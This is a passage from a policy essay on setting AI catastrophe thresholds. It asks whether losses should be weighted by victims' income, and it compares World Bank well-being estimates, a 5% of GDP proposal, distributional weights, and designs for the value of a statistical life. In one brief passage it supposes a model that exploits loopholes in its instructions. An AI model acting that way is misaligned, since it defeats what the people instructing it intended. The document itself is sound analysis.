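Both methods also treat $300 of lost property as $300 less to spend within a year. If people could borrow to spread the loss over three years, spending $100 less in each, they would suffer a little less, and the total would fall to about $32 billion. If the lost property included the tools or stock people earn a living with, their incomes would fall too and the loss would be larger.

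Weights as high as 50 or 239 need some caution. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), a guide to weighting for US agencies, recommends a maximum weight of 5, for incomes of about $14,000 after taxes and benefits, and a minimum of 0.2, for incomes of about $140,000. Economists know little about how much a dollar is worth to people outside that income range, and without limits the effects on the very poor could outweigh everyone else's. The guide acknowledges that the exact limits are arbitrary. An income of $1,000 is far below the range, so the figures for Case B extrapolate well beyond the evidence. But even with a maximum weight of 5, Case B counts as $3 billion, three times California's threshold.

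### From damaged property to lost well-being

Hallegatte and colleagues do not apply a weight directly to the damage. They model what happens to people after they lose property, in four steps:

1. **Assets.** They estimate how much property a disaster destroys, separately for the poorest fifth of each country and for everyone else.
2. **Income.** They work out how much income the lost assets would have produced. A herder who loses a third of a herd is likely to lose a third of the income from it, while a pension paid from the national budget barely changes.
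3. **Consumption.** They subtract whatever people can replace with savings, insurance, money from relatives or government aid.
4. **Well-being.** They convert lost consumption into lost well-being with an *η* of 1.5. They then express the result as the fall in national consumption that would do the same damage to well-being if the whole population shared it.

The floods in Mumbai in July 2005 illustrate the method. They destroyed assets worth about 35 billion rupees. Government support covered roughly 10% of households' asset losses and there was little insurance, so consumption fell by 39 billion rupees in all. Poor households were 71% more likely than the average household to be flooded, and when flooded they lost about 60% more relative to their wealth than other households did. After accounting for this, Hallegatte and colleagues put the loss of well-being at 60 billion rupees, about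 1.7 times the damage, not including the effects of the deaths.

*Unbreakable*, a World Bank report, estimates that floods, storms, earthquakes and tsunamis destroy $327 billion in assets in an average year across 117 countries, and that the loss of well-being is equivalent to $520 billion. The poorest fifth of people bear 11% of the asset losses and 47% of the well-being losses.

Measuring losses by well-being changes which protective measures look worthwhile. The study compares two programmes, each of which would reduce the share of the population exposed to disasters by 5%. One protects only the poorest fifth and prevents $7 billion of damage a year, while the other protects only the remaining four fifths and prevents $19 billion. Measured by well-being, the first is worth $40 billion and the second $22 billion. If a government accepts the study's *η* but compares only the damage prevented,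 it will wrongly choose the second programme.

Later World Bank work supports the general finding but estimates that the poorest bear a smaller share of the harm. *Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters* (Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, across 132 countries, the poorest fifth bear 9% of asset losses but 33% of well-being losses. Each dollar of damage reduces well-being as much as an evenly shared $2 fall in national consumption. People in low-income countries lose 67% more well-being per dollar of damage than people in high-income countries, and take 56% longer to recover.

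*Coverage or Intensity of Support?* (Middelanis, Jafino and Kawasoe, 2026) gives the newest global totals, covering 131 countries. It estimates that in an average year, $589 billion of damage leads to $758 billion of lost consumption and a loss of well-being equivalent to $1,143 billion, or $1.94 of lost well-being per dollar of damage. The newer estimate uses different damage data and covers more countries than the 2017 one, so the rise since then does not show that disasters are getting worse. Haiti has the highest losses relative to its economy, with average yearly damage of over 5% of GDP and a loss of well-being equivalent to more than 18%.

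The ratio of about 2 is much lower than the weight of 50 in Case B mainly because the World Bank's researchers compare people only with others in the same country. A supplement to the 2025 study by Middelanis and colleagues lists every country's ratio of asset losses to well-being losses. It is 34% for Kenya and 50% for the United Kingdom, so a dollar of damage counts as about $2.90 in Kenya and $2.00 in the UK. But each figure is relative to that country's own consumption. If the researchers had also weighted between countries, using their *η* of 1.5 and the average incomes in the supplement, a dollar lost by an average Kenyan would count about 28 times as much as one lost by an average Briton.

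Applying Kenya's ratio to the $600 million in Case B gives a loss of about $1.75 billion, which is above California's threshold even without weighting between countries. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from natural disasters. A cyberattack could spare people's houses but take the savings they would have used to recover, which an earthquake may leave intact.

### A threshold of 5% of GDP

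Nobody appears to have adopted a weighted dollar figure for AI catastrophes, but one group has proposed a relative threshold, which is set as a share of a population or an economy. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) define critical harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic loss and damage equal to 5% of a country's GDP. They want researchers who test AI models for use in Africa to adopt this definition.

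They object to the AI companies' figures of hundreds of billions of dollars because most African countries could almost never recover from such a loss. Their main example compares a $200 billion disaster in Kenya with one in the UK. Kenya's GDP is about $130 billion, so the loss would be roughly 150% of a year's output. It would exhaust Kenya's $10 billion in foreign reserves, risk a collapse of the currency, and probably require an international bailout lasting decades. In the UK, where GDP is about $3.6 trillion, the same loss would be 6% of a year's output. The government could use its $175 billion in reserves and borrow the remaining $25 billion, and insurers would cover a significant part.

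The example is simplified, since a government would not normally pay for a disaster by emptying its reserves, but it still illustrates the central point. A test designer using OpenAI's severe-harm figure would not count an economic disaster in Kenya until it cost more than the country produces in a year.

São Tomé and Príncipe has the smallest GDP in Africa, at about $822 million, which is less than California's $1 billion threshold. Ireri and colleagues would check risks there against losses of about $40 million, or 5% of GDP. They chose 5% because they think a country could probably recover from such a loss, while a much lower figure would include too many risks that are not severe. They accept that the exact percentage is debatable and expect to revise it if it misses extreme cases.

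The threshold for deaths is still an absolute number, but it depends on speed. Thousands of deaths or grave injuries over months are enough, as are hundreds within weeks. These figures are based on recent African atrocities and political crises, including the killing of hundreds of civilians in about 24 hours at Axum, Ethiopia, in 2020, and at least 3,000 deaths over five months in Côte d'Ivoire after its 2010 election. The idea is that people can cope with slow harm more easily than sudden harm.

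This does little for small groups. Case A's 45 deaths are too few to qualify, and Case C's 200 are too few for a harm that lasts a year. Case D qualifies with 5,000, as it does under OpenAI's framework. Ireri and colleagues are also stricter than California about causation, counting a harm only if it would not have happened without frontier AI. But they deliberately avoid a fixed list of mechanisms, so a dosing error could qualify if it killed enough people quickly enough.

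### Tests designed for other conditions

Ireri and colleagues argue that a better threshold would achieve little if testers never examined how harm in Africa could reach it. They treat risk as a combination of a hazard (such as a faulty or misused model), the weaknesses that let it do damage, and the people and systems exposed to it. The same flaw in a model can therefore do much more harm where the surrounding systems are weak.

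Their evidence is mostly about health systems. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, and the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal health coverage. About 1% of the world's health data comes from African countries. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary healthcare clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

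Safety tests often examine a model's answers but not the clinic, power supply or staff around it. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 cases. A pharmacist in a well-staffed hospital might catch most of these errors, while most might reach the patient in a clinic with one overworked nurse and no pharmacist, even though the test result would be the same in both places. Ireri and colleagues therefore warn against safeguards that depend on constant human oversight, and recommend designs that fail safely when the power, the internet connection or the supervisor is missing.

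To estimate risk, they suggest that AI specialists, who may be abroad, judge what a model can do, while African health officials, biosecurity specialists and conflict analysts judge the local consequences. They recommend that groups with little money start with historical comparisons and simple scenarios, then study only the most serious risks in depth.

They do not think Africa needs its own theory of how models come to pursue the wrong goals. Training methods and model designs are the same everywhere, so a model that exploits loopholes in its instructions could do so in Lagos or London. But local languages and conditions bring out different flaws, and the amount of damage that follows also varies.

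The argument is persuasive about what testers should examine, but it does not show how often current tests miss a severe danger. It relies mainly on infrastructure statistics and past experience, such as the malaria eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s, which applied much the same plan worldwide and failed in Africa. A weak electricity grid can also limit harm, because a clinic without power cannot use the model.

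### What 5% means in different countries

A share of GDP produces very different thresholds in different countries.

| Country | GDP | 5% of GDP | Compared with California's $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | About 1/24 |
| Any country with this GDP | $20 billion | $1 billion | Equal |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 6.5 times |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 180 times |

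The 5% rule is stricter than California's only in countries with a GDP below $20 billion. In Kenya, the example Ireri and colleagues use to argue that existing thresholds are too high, it would allow more than six times as much damage as California's rule before the harm counted. It is stricter than OpenAI's figure in any country with a GDP below $4 trillion. Their complaint that thresholds are too high therefore holds against the companies, but mostly not against the American states.

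Under Ireri and colleagues' rule, a loss of $179 billion in the UK would fall below the threshold. They designed the rule for African countries, so this result comes partly from using it where they did not intend. The result would matter if a legislature in a rich country copied the formula.

The rule also doesn't account for how many people are affected. If losses fell evenly, people in São Tomé and Britain would each lose 5% of a year's income at the threshold, and with logarithmic utility each person would lose the same amount of well-being. But Britain has about 300 times as many people, so its total loss would be about 300 times as large. A share of GDP measures the harm to a country as a whole, regardless of its population. That may be the right measure of whether a government can cope, but it is a poor measure of how much people suffer in total.

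Losses that are spread across borders create a similar problem. If an attack on a regional payment network cost ten countries 4% of GDP each, no single country's loss would reach the threshold, however large the combined loss.

Like a national death toll, a loss measured as a share of national GDP hides who within the country bears it. Hallegatte and colleagues found that a project preventing $1 million of damage a year is worth $1.4 million in well-being in Vietnam's Binh Dinh province and $3.4 million in Kien Giang. Both projects would save the same share of Vietnam's GDP.

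Whether Case B crosses the 5% threshold depends on where the national border lies. Its 2 million people have a combined income of about $2 billion a year. If they made up a whole country with a GDP of that size, the threshold would be $100 million, and the $600 million loss would be six times that amount. If they lived in one region of Kenya, the same loss would be less than 0.5% of Kenya's GDP. To reach Kenya's threshold of $6.5 billion, an attack confined to the region would have to destroy property worth more than three years of its residents' income.

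## Should losses count for more when poorer people bear them?

With distributional weights, the $600 million that poor victims lose in Case B counts as $30 billion or more. Few economists would deny that a dollar matters more to those victims than to a typical shareholder, but many still oppose using weights in official decisions. Their arguments mostly concern cost-benefit analysis, in which officials add up a policy's expected gains and losses in dollars, but they are also relevant to any law that counts losses in dollars.

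### The test behind an unweighted total

In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each defended a way of judging policies that help some people and hurt others. A policy passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay.

Suppose an AI service is worth $700 million to its well-off users but also makes the attack in Case B possible. The service passes because the users could repay every victim and still keep $100 million, which would leave nobody worse off. But it passes even if they don't repay the victims, in which case 2 million people lose 30% of a year's income.

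Let *xᵢ* be the gain or loss to person *i* in dollars, and *wᵢ* the weight on that person's dollars. The weighted total is

*w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ*.

The Kaldor-Hicks test sets every weight to 1, so an analyst who leaves weights out has still chosen weights. In the example, the total is +$100 million if everyone has a weight of 1, but −$29.3 billion if the victims have a weight of 50. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) notes that official US guidance came to call ordinary estimates "traditionally weighted", a term consistent with this reasoning and perhaps chosen because of it.

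One defence of equal weights is that governments adopt thousands of policies, so people who lose from one will probably gain from others. This is plausible for roads and drains but much less so for a rare disaster, because people who die can't benefit from later policies, and people who lose their savings may not either.

Hicks also conceded, on the last page of his 1939 paper, that nearly any real compensation, such as a change in taxes, would itself affect production (quoted in Hemel (2022), *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance*). An economist should count any resulting loss before approving the policy.

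### Two separate reasons for weights

The usual argument for weights is that an extra dollar adds less to well-being the more money a person has, as the weight formula assumes. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising its own proposals, relies on it. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth describes the aim as making each recorded dollar represent the same amount of welfare, whoever receives it. Someone can accept this argument without caring about equality, because these weights help find the policy with the largest total well-being.

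Matthew Adler's prioritarian argument, discussed earlier for deaths, gives poor people's losses extra weight even after the analyst has converted dollars into well-being. The full weight on a dollar is then proportional to

*g′(u) × u′(c)*,

where *u′(c)* is the well-being that one more dollar adds at income *c*, and *g′(u)* is the moral importance of one more unit of well-being for someone at level *u*.

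Suppose well-being is the natural logarithm of income divided by $500, so that it is zero at an income of $500. Someone on $1,000 then has 0.69 units and someone on $50,000 has 4.61. Diminishing marginal utility alone makes a lost dollar count 50 times as much for the poorer person. Giving mild priority to the worse off, by valuing the square root of well-being, multiplies that by about 2.6, for a weight of about 129. If well-being is instead zero at $100, the weight is about 82. Prioritarians must therefore also judge what income makes a life no better than nothing, and they cannot get that from market data.

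*Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* (2023) argues that officials should keep the two reasons apart, using weights for diminishing marginal utility but not for concern about how well-being is distributed. This has some merit, because economists can at least gather evidence on how much people value extra money at different incomes, while how much priority to give worse-off people is a moral question that a minister could answer openly. In Case B, both reasons support adjusting the weight in the same direction and differ only over how large it should be.

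### Would taxes help the poor more cheaply?

The best-known objection comes from the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who argued in 1994 that governments should redistribute through income taxes and design other laws for efficiency. Suppose a safeguard would cost well-off customers $10 million and prevent $6 million of damage to poorer people. If the poorer group's losses are given a weight of 2, the benefit counts as $12 million and the safeguard looks worthwhile. But the government could instead tax the well-off $8 million and give the money to the poorer group, which would leave each group $2 million better off than the safeguard would.

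Taxes discourage people from earning, but Kaplow and Shavell argue that a law favouring the poor does too, because it also reduces how much better off a person becomes by earning more. The law also wastes money, here by spending $10 million to prevent $6 million of damage.

Hemel describes a related result from the economists Robin Boadway and Michael Keen. If a government has already redistributed through taxes to the point where the losses in well-being from doing more would equal the gains, then under certain assumptions the unweighted test also identifies the policy that is best for total well-being. Another legal scholar, David Weisbach, opposes weights because a tax authority can see most of a household's income, whereas an agency writing rules about car brakes sees only a small part of the household's life.

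Critics reply that the compensating taxes are often never imposed. Hemel answers this well for federal agencies, which would use weights only if the president wanted more redistribution. A president who wants that can change tax regulations and enforcement, even without Congress. The answer works less well for an AI company deciding which dangers to test for, because a company cannot tax anyone.

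Protecting poorer people from disasters may also discourage work less than a tax does. The legal scholar Christine Jolls has argued that people may respond less to redistribution when its effects on them are uncertain. Someone seems unlikely to turn down a promotion because poorer people are better protected against a rare cyberattack.

The tax objection is much weaker across borders. If the users of the AI service live in California and the victims in Case B live in another country, no government can routinely tax the first group and pay the second. Foreign aid could compensate the victims, but nobody adjusts aid budgets to match the side effects of each new technology. Kaplow and Shavell compare a costly safeguard with a cheaper transfer, but in this case there is no transfer to replace the safeguard. Transfers can also fail within a country, as the small amount of government support after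 the Mumbai floods shows.

Death is a more complicated exception, because nobody can compensate the dead, but a government could pay people beforehand for bearing a small risk. A resident who faces a one-in-a-million chance of dying might sensibly prefer $50 to a safeguard. Such a payment works only if the resident knows about the risk and somebody offers the money. It also stops working as the risk grows, because most people would accept no sum for near-certain death. So the objection is strong for property losses in one country with a working welfare system and has some force for small risks to life there, but it has very little force for a catastrophe that strikes poor people abroad.

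### Who chooses the weights?

Weights depend on the elasticity of marginal utility, *η*, for which official bodies use different values. The weights below are for a household relative to someone on the reference income.

| Source of *η* | Value | Weight at half the reference income | Weight at one fiftieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM Treasury, for discounting future benefits | 1.0 | 2.0 | 50 |
| HM Treasury, for distributional weights | 1.3 | 2.5 | 162 |
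| US guidance of 2023 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 239 |
| Groom and Maddison, a 2018 British estimate | 1.5 | 2.8 | 354 |

The differences are small for moderately poor households and very large for people as poor as those in Case B. The British government uses two values for what is in principle the same quantity. A separate guide, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, assumes 1.0 when comparing people today with richer people in the future.

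Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, thinks better data will not settle the matter. There is no objective way to compare one person's well-being with another's, so every method of estimating weights relies on strong assumptions, and someone has to choose the weights by judgement. Hammitt adds that, at a given income, weights should probably be smaller for older people, partly because they have less time left to live.

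This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents 1.4 as a scientific constant, but it does not support giving everybody a weight of 1. Equal weighting means setting *η* at 0, which is also a judgement and is further from the published estimates than any value in the table.

The choice can become political, as it has in the United States. Circular A-4 is guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on how agencies should analyse regulations. In the 2003 version, OMB asked agencies to describe separately who would gain and who would lose, without using weights. In November 2023, under President Biden, OMB published a revision that let agencies use weights and recommended an *η* of 1.4. According to Febrizio and colleagues, agencies still had to produce estimates with every weight set to 1, but they could treat the weighted figure as the main one unless it was less informative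 about the regulation's effects on welfare.

The revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from January 2025. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025), and OMB did so in February. Yet Trump had himself expressed concern about distribution in 2020, when, as Hemel notes, he defended deregulation by calling regulation "stealth taxation, especially on the poor".

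Some critics had expected the reversal. A comment on the draft from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, *On Draft Circular A4, Behavioral Biases, and Discount Rates*, warned that such guidance would be revised repeatedly "as the political winds blow". Another comment from the centre, *Distributional Weights Should Be Dropped from the Draft Circular A-4*, objected that weights hide a value judgement in the numbers and make a decision look more scientific than it is. According to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025), most of the nine experts the government asked to review the draft thought its changes to distributional analysis were unwise.

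Britain has kept its weights. HM Treasury uses the national median as the reference income and adjusts incomes for household size. In its guide, last updated on 5 February 2026, it tells officials to scale this kind of analysis to the size of a proposal's distributional effects. They must always show the weighted figure beside the unweighted one. This is a decent reply to the complaint about buried judgements, because a minister can see how much the weights changed the result.

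Neither country's weights would do much for foreign victims, because weighting has no effect on losses that officials leave out, whatever *η* they use. The British guide assesses costs and benefits for UK society, so it would usually exclude the people in Case B unless they lived in Britain. The 2023 American revision told agencies to count some effects on noncitizens abroad, but that guidance was withdrawn with the rest of the document.

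### Pricing a risk of death

Most of the most expensive American regulations save lives, so analysts have to compare deaths with dollars. They use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, scaled up to one death. The VSL doesn't measure how much money someone would accept in exchange for certain death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so their VSL is $10 million.

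Richer people can pay more for safety, so a VSL measured separately for each income group rises with income. On Hemel's figures, the VSL of the richest 1% of Americans would be 9 to 18 times that of other people. Federal agencies avoid this by using one value for every American. In *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Sunstein calls the uniform value established practice. He reports that its supporters say it respects people as equals and treats harm to poor people as seriously as harm to wealthy ones.

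A uniform value can cause problems once an analyst adds weights. Hemel shows this with a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new American cars, to stop drivers reversing over people. A camera cost about $43 in a car that already had a display screen and $132 in a car without one. Hemel assumed that manufacturers would pass these costs on to buyers, and divided the costs among income groups by the number of cars each group owned. Each household's weight was the average household income, $67,000, divided by its own income, so a dollar counted as $6.70 for a household on $10,000.

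| How the analyst values lives and dollars | Net result, with a middle estimate of costs |
|---|---|
| Same VSL for everyone, no weights (current US practice) | −$37 million |
| VSL rises in proportion to income, no weights | −$9 million |
| VSL rises in proportion to income, with weights | −204 million weighted dollars |
| Same VSL for everyone, with weights | +56 million weighted dollars |

The rule comes close to breaking even without weights, but adding them makes it either clearly bad or clearly good, depending on whether the value of a statistical life (VSL) is lower for a poor person than for a rich one.

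Hemel's simpler example shows why. Suppose a safety device adds $9 to the price of a car and saves one life per million cars. At a VSL of $10 million, the average buyer gets $10 worth of safety, for a gain of $1. A buyer with a tenth of the average income might have a VSL of $1 million. That buyer gets $1 worth of safety for $9 and would rather have kept the money. Weights then make the $8 loss count ten times as much. If the analyst instead values the same buyer's safety at $10, the loss becomes a $1 gain, which the weights magnify. The device then appears most beneficial for the people who are least willing to pay for it.

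Poor people's willingness to pay may be a bad guide to what they want from government, though. Hemel cites the economist Jeremy Horpedahl's review of American opinion surveys, which found that people on lower incomes often supported health and safety regulation more strongly than people on higher incomes did.

Price changes can also undo a rule's intended benefits in less visible ways. For example, cleaner air may raise rents and push out the tenants it was meant to help. The British government commissioned the Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) partly to examine how benefits in one market pass through into others. Analysts often lack the data to trace these effects, and Hemel worries that they would fill the gaps with their own biases or those of lobbyists. Mainly for such practical reasons, Hemel would keep the current American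 approach, which uses the same VSL for everybody and no distributional weights. Hemel also thinks that official figures valuing some lives far below others would send a harmful message.

### It matters who pays

In the camera example, the people the rule protects also pay for it. With AI, they may be different people, because a developer passes the cost of safeguards on to its customers, while the victims of an attack may never have used the model.

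Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and prevents one expected death among people who earn $1,000 a year. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million at an income of $50,000. If it falls in proportion to income, it is $200,000 at an income of $1,000. The poorer people's dollars get a weight of 50.

| Method | Net benefit if people on $50,000 pay | Net benefit if the protected people pay |
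|---|---|---|
| VSL varies with income, no weights | −$4.8 million | −$4.8 million |
| Same VSL, no weights | +$5 million | +$5 million |
| VSL varies with income, with weights | +$5 million | −$240 million |
| Same VSL, with weights | +$495 million | +$250 million |

The third method is the standard form of weighting, and the only one whose recommendation depends on who pays. It approves the safeguard when richer people pay and rejects it when people living on $1,000 would together have to pay $5 million, which seems right. The warning that weights count against life-saving rules therefore applies to rules whose costs fall on the poor. The costs of a safeguard on a frontier model are less likely to fall on the poor than the costs of a part required in every car.

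In the third method, the lower VSL and the higher weight cancel out exactly, so every death counts the same. This requires *η* to equal the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. The US Department of Transportation assumed 0.55% in 2011 and 1% in 2013, and one study that Hemel cites estimated 2.24% for low-income workers. With the 2023 guidance's *η* of 1.4, the death of a person on half the average income would count as much as 1.3 deaths at the average income if the figure is 1%, and just under 0.6 if it is 2.24%. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* objects that weights would protect people unequally because of this mismatch.

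The VSL approach places more value on reducing a risk for richer people and for people already in greater danger. In 2014, Matthew Adler, James Hammitt and Nicolas Treich showed that methods based on adding up well-being, with or without priority to the worse off, don't necessarily rank risk reductions this way. Analysts who object to valuing rich people's safety more highly can therefore still compare risks with costs, but they have to say how well-being depends on wealth and how much priority the worse off receive.

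### The 1995 dispute over lives in poor countries

Applying different VSLs in different countries led to a dispute about climate change. For the second report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, economists led by David Pearce estimated the damage from warming. They valued a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million and a death in the poorest countries at a tenth of that or less.

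Campaigners and delegates from developing countries were outraged. The economists replied that their figures measured what people could pay to reduce their own risks, not their worth as people, and kept the figures in their chapter. But governments had to approve the report's summary line by line, and the version they accepted in 1995 recorded that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

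The economists' lower figure made sense for policies that poor countries pay for themselves. A government that values safety at rich-country prices might spend money on reducing a small risk when its citizens would rather spend it on clean water. But rich countries had produced most of the emissions, so most of the people dying had not caused the deaths. Using the lower figure made it look cheaper to impose a risk on poor people than on rich ones. Weights would have removed much of the gap, because a VSL ten times lower, multiplied by a weight ten times higher, gives the same result as in a rich country.

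Using one value per country, as American agencies do, avoids the dispute within a country but not between countries. Two people with the same income who live on opposite sides of a border can have very different official values if one country is rich and the other is poor. The casualty thresholds for AI do better on this point, since California's law treats 51 deaths the same wherever in the world they occur.

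### What changes when the total is a trigger

Several of the objections to weights apply only indirectly to a harm threshold, because it classifies events rather than comparing a policy's benefits with its costs. Classifying Case B as a catastrophe costs no one money until a developer studies the danger or adds safeguards, and California's law mostly requires developers to assess and disclose. The objections about taxes and prices would matter more if the same threshold let an agency block a model, because blocking it could also deprive poor people of a service they use.

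A trigger compares the weighted total with a fixed sum, so the choice of reference income can decide whether the trigger is met. With an *η* of 1 and a reference income of $50,000, Case B counts as $30 billion. With a reference income of $1,000, it counts as $600 million, which is below California's $1 billion trigger. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't have this problem, because changing the reference income multiplies every gain and loss by the same factor, so a policy that passed before still passes. National guidance normally uses the country's own median income, but there is no equally natural choice for harm that could happen anywhere.

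Once legislators have chosen a reference income, the exact value of *η* matters less for the very poor than the long argument about it suggests. With a reference of $50,000, any *η* above about 0.13 puts Case B over the threshold. The value matters much more when victims are only somewhat poorer than the reference income. An attack that did $500 million of damage to people on $30,000 would count as $971 million with the British *η* of 1.3 and $1.02 billion with the American 1.4, and only the second figure is over the $1 billion threshold. An analyst can show a minister both figures, as HM Treasury requires, but a law has to classify the event as catastrophic or not.

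HM Treasury tells officials not to reject a proposal just because its ratio of benefits to costs is below a set figure, since the ratio leaves out too much. Legislators have a stronger reason to use this kind of cutoff, because developers need to know in advance which risks the law covers.

Weights should also apply only to the dollar half of California's threshold. If drafters merged deaths and damage into one total, they would need a value of a statistical life (VSL) and would have to repeat the 1995 dispute. The 45 deaths in Case A come to about $470 million at the $10.5 million that Hemel uses for American lives, but only $9 million at $200,000 each. Legislators don't have to choose between those figures if they count casualties separately.

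## What would a threshold that takes distribution into account look like?

No AI company or American legislature has adopted a catastrophe threshold that depends on who bears the harm. Apart from the proposal to count losses of 5% of a country's GDP, the closest published recommendations come from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) tries to define the "intolerable" risks that 16 companies promised in Seoul to set thresholds for.

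### The Berkeley recommendations

The Berkeley definition of intolerable risk includes severe harm to human rights and severe inequality. It also covers harm from a chain of related events, which California's single-incident rule leaves out. The first draft, in November 2024, dealt only with capabilities that malicious people could use. Raman and colleagues widened the scope after a workshop that December, partly because they had come to think that the most likely serious harms would build up gradually as hospitals, lenders and employers adopted AI.

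They recommend thresholds for eight categories of risk, four of which could cover harm to particular groups:

- **Discrimination:** a model's bias exceeds accepted industry standards and leads to substantially different outcomes for different groups.
- **Socioeconomic disruption:** AI displaces so many jobs that large subpopulations become impoverished and cannot subsist.
- **Toxicity:** a model complies with requests for illegal toxic content, which includes sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent.
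- **Cyber operations:** a model makes attacks more effective against targets that attackers previously left alone.

The toxicity threshold would have covered the illegal images among those Grok made, but the company and state definitions do not. The threshold doesn't require casualties, and testers can check before release whether a model complies with requests for such images.

The other three are harder to apply. Nobody can test one model for its effect on national employment, and "substantial" has no set figure. Raman and colleagues say they are offering a template rather than drawing red lines, and their examples of finished thresholds contain blanks such as "x%" for others to fill in. They ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds and accept that crossing one may sometimes call for more safeguards rather than a halt.

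### Seven designs compared

The table compares seven ways of adding distribution to California's rule of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The community share, individual ceiling, weighted loss and running total keep California's list of mechanisms (weapons, autonomous crimes and loss of control), so they exclude the dosing error in Case C however large it is. Case D, with 5,000 deaths, already counts as a catastrophe, so the table instead shows whether each design takes into account that one group died at 46 times the rate of everyone else.

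| Design | Draft wording | Precedent or proposer | Case A (small group) | Case B (poor region) | Case C (accumulation) | Case D (uneven catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community share | An incident also counts if it kills or seriously injures at least 20 people who make up at least 10% of a settlement listed in the census. | The "substantial part" test in the Srebrenica genocide case | Counts: 45 of 60 | Does not count: no casualties | Does not count: victims live in many places | Gap ignored |
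| Individual ceiling | A model may not add more than 1 in 10,000 to any person's yearly risk of death. | British and US nuclear safety rules | Breach if the attack is likelier than 1 in 7,500 a year | No breach: no deaths | Risk of 1 in 500 is high enough, but wrong mechanism | Depends on the probability and the group's size |
| Weighted loss | Multiply each person's loss by $50,000 divided by their income, using a factor of at least 1 and at most 5. | British Treasury guidance; the 5% of GDP proposal is related | No change | Counts: $3 billion | No change | Gap ignored |
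| Running total | Add up casualties and losses from incidents with a common cause over 12 months. | SB 1047; the July 2025 draft of SB 53 | No change: one incident | No change: one incident | Large enough at 200 deaths, but wrong mechanism | Gap ignored |
| Rights test | A risk also counts if a model could contribute to a grave breach of fundamental rights, by any mechanism. | EU AI Act; Raman and colleagues | Probably counts | Arguable | Counts as discrimination | Gap may count as discrimination |
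| One-victim report | A developer must report any death, serious injury or loss above $1 million to which its model materially contributed. | Incident rules in California, New York and the EU | Reported, not a catastrophe | Reported, not a catastrophe | Reported if someone traces the deaths to the model | Reported, gap not recorded |
| Exposure statement | For each catastrophic risk and reported incident, a developer must state which places and groups are most exposed. | Risk-management standards that ask who is affected | No change in status | No change in status | No change in status | Gap recorded |

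Since capabilities trigger most safeguards, a threshold design can change a release decision only if it leads companies to test for something they would otherwise ignore, or to act at a lower level of capability.

### Counting by community or by person

The community share would include Case A, but it needs a minimum number of victims. Without one, a single death in a household of two would be a 50% loss and would count as a catastrophe. Almost everyone belongs to a family or team that small, so nearly any fatal incident would qualify.

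The one-tenth rule matters only in places with 500 residents or fewer, because in larger places a tenth of the population is more than 50 people and California's rule already covers the incident. In the smaller places, it lowers the casualty threshold to 20, or to a tenth of the population if that is higher. Legislators could simply set a lower number for small places. The minimum of 20 also creates a new gap, because a settlement of 15 people could never qualify, even if everyone in it died.

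Someone also has to define the community. A developer could argue that the settlement in Case A belongs to a district of 6,000 people, where 45 deaths are less than 1%. A regulator could draw a boundary around the victims after the event. Using settlements already listed in a census prevents both, but it leaves out nomadic people and many informal settlements. False alarms should be rare if the incident must also involve one of California's mechanisms.

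The community share would hardly ever change a release decision, because safeguards against a chemical attack on a city already protect the settlement too.

An individual ceiling has a better chance, because it limits risk before anyone is hurt. The United States, like Britain, has a precedent. *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a collection of official limits posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal that a nuclear plant should add less than 0.1% to people's background risk of death from accidents or cancer. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 when the commission set the goal, so the limit for early deaths is about 1 in 2 million a year.

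A limit relative to background risk could give less protection to people who are already in more danger. If regulators calculated it separately for a group with twice the usual accident rate, they would let a developer impose twice as much extra risk on that group. The commission avoids this by using one national baseline, and an AI rule should do the same or use an absolute figure, as the draft wording does.

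An individual risk ceiling would also block a trade that some safety standards allow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a company may accept one risk if it has reduced others by at least as much. A developer could use that principle to offset a higher risk to one village with a lower risk to a city. The ceiling would prevent this if the risk to the villagers exceeded it.

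The weakness is still the data, since a developer could comply by choosing a low estimate, while a cautious regulator could choose a high one and flag almost every capable model. Raman and colleagues suggest that, in studies of how much a model helps an attacker, a range that overlaps the threshold should trigger more testing. That would be sensible here too, though more testing may not narrow a range that depends mostly on what attackers want.

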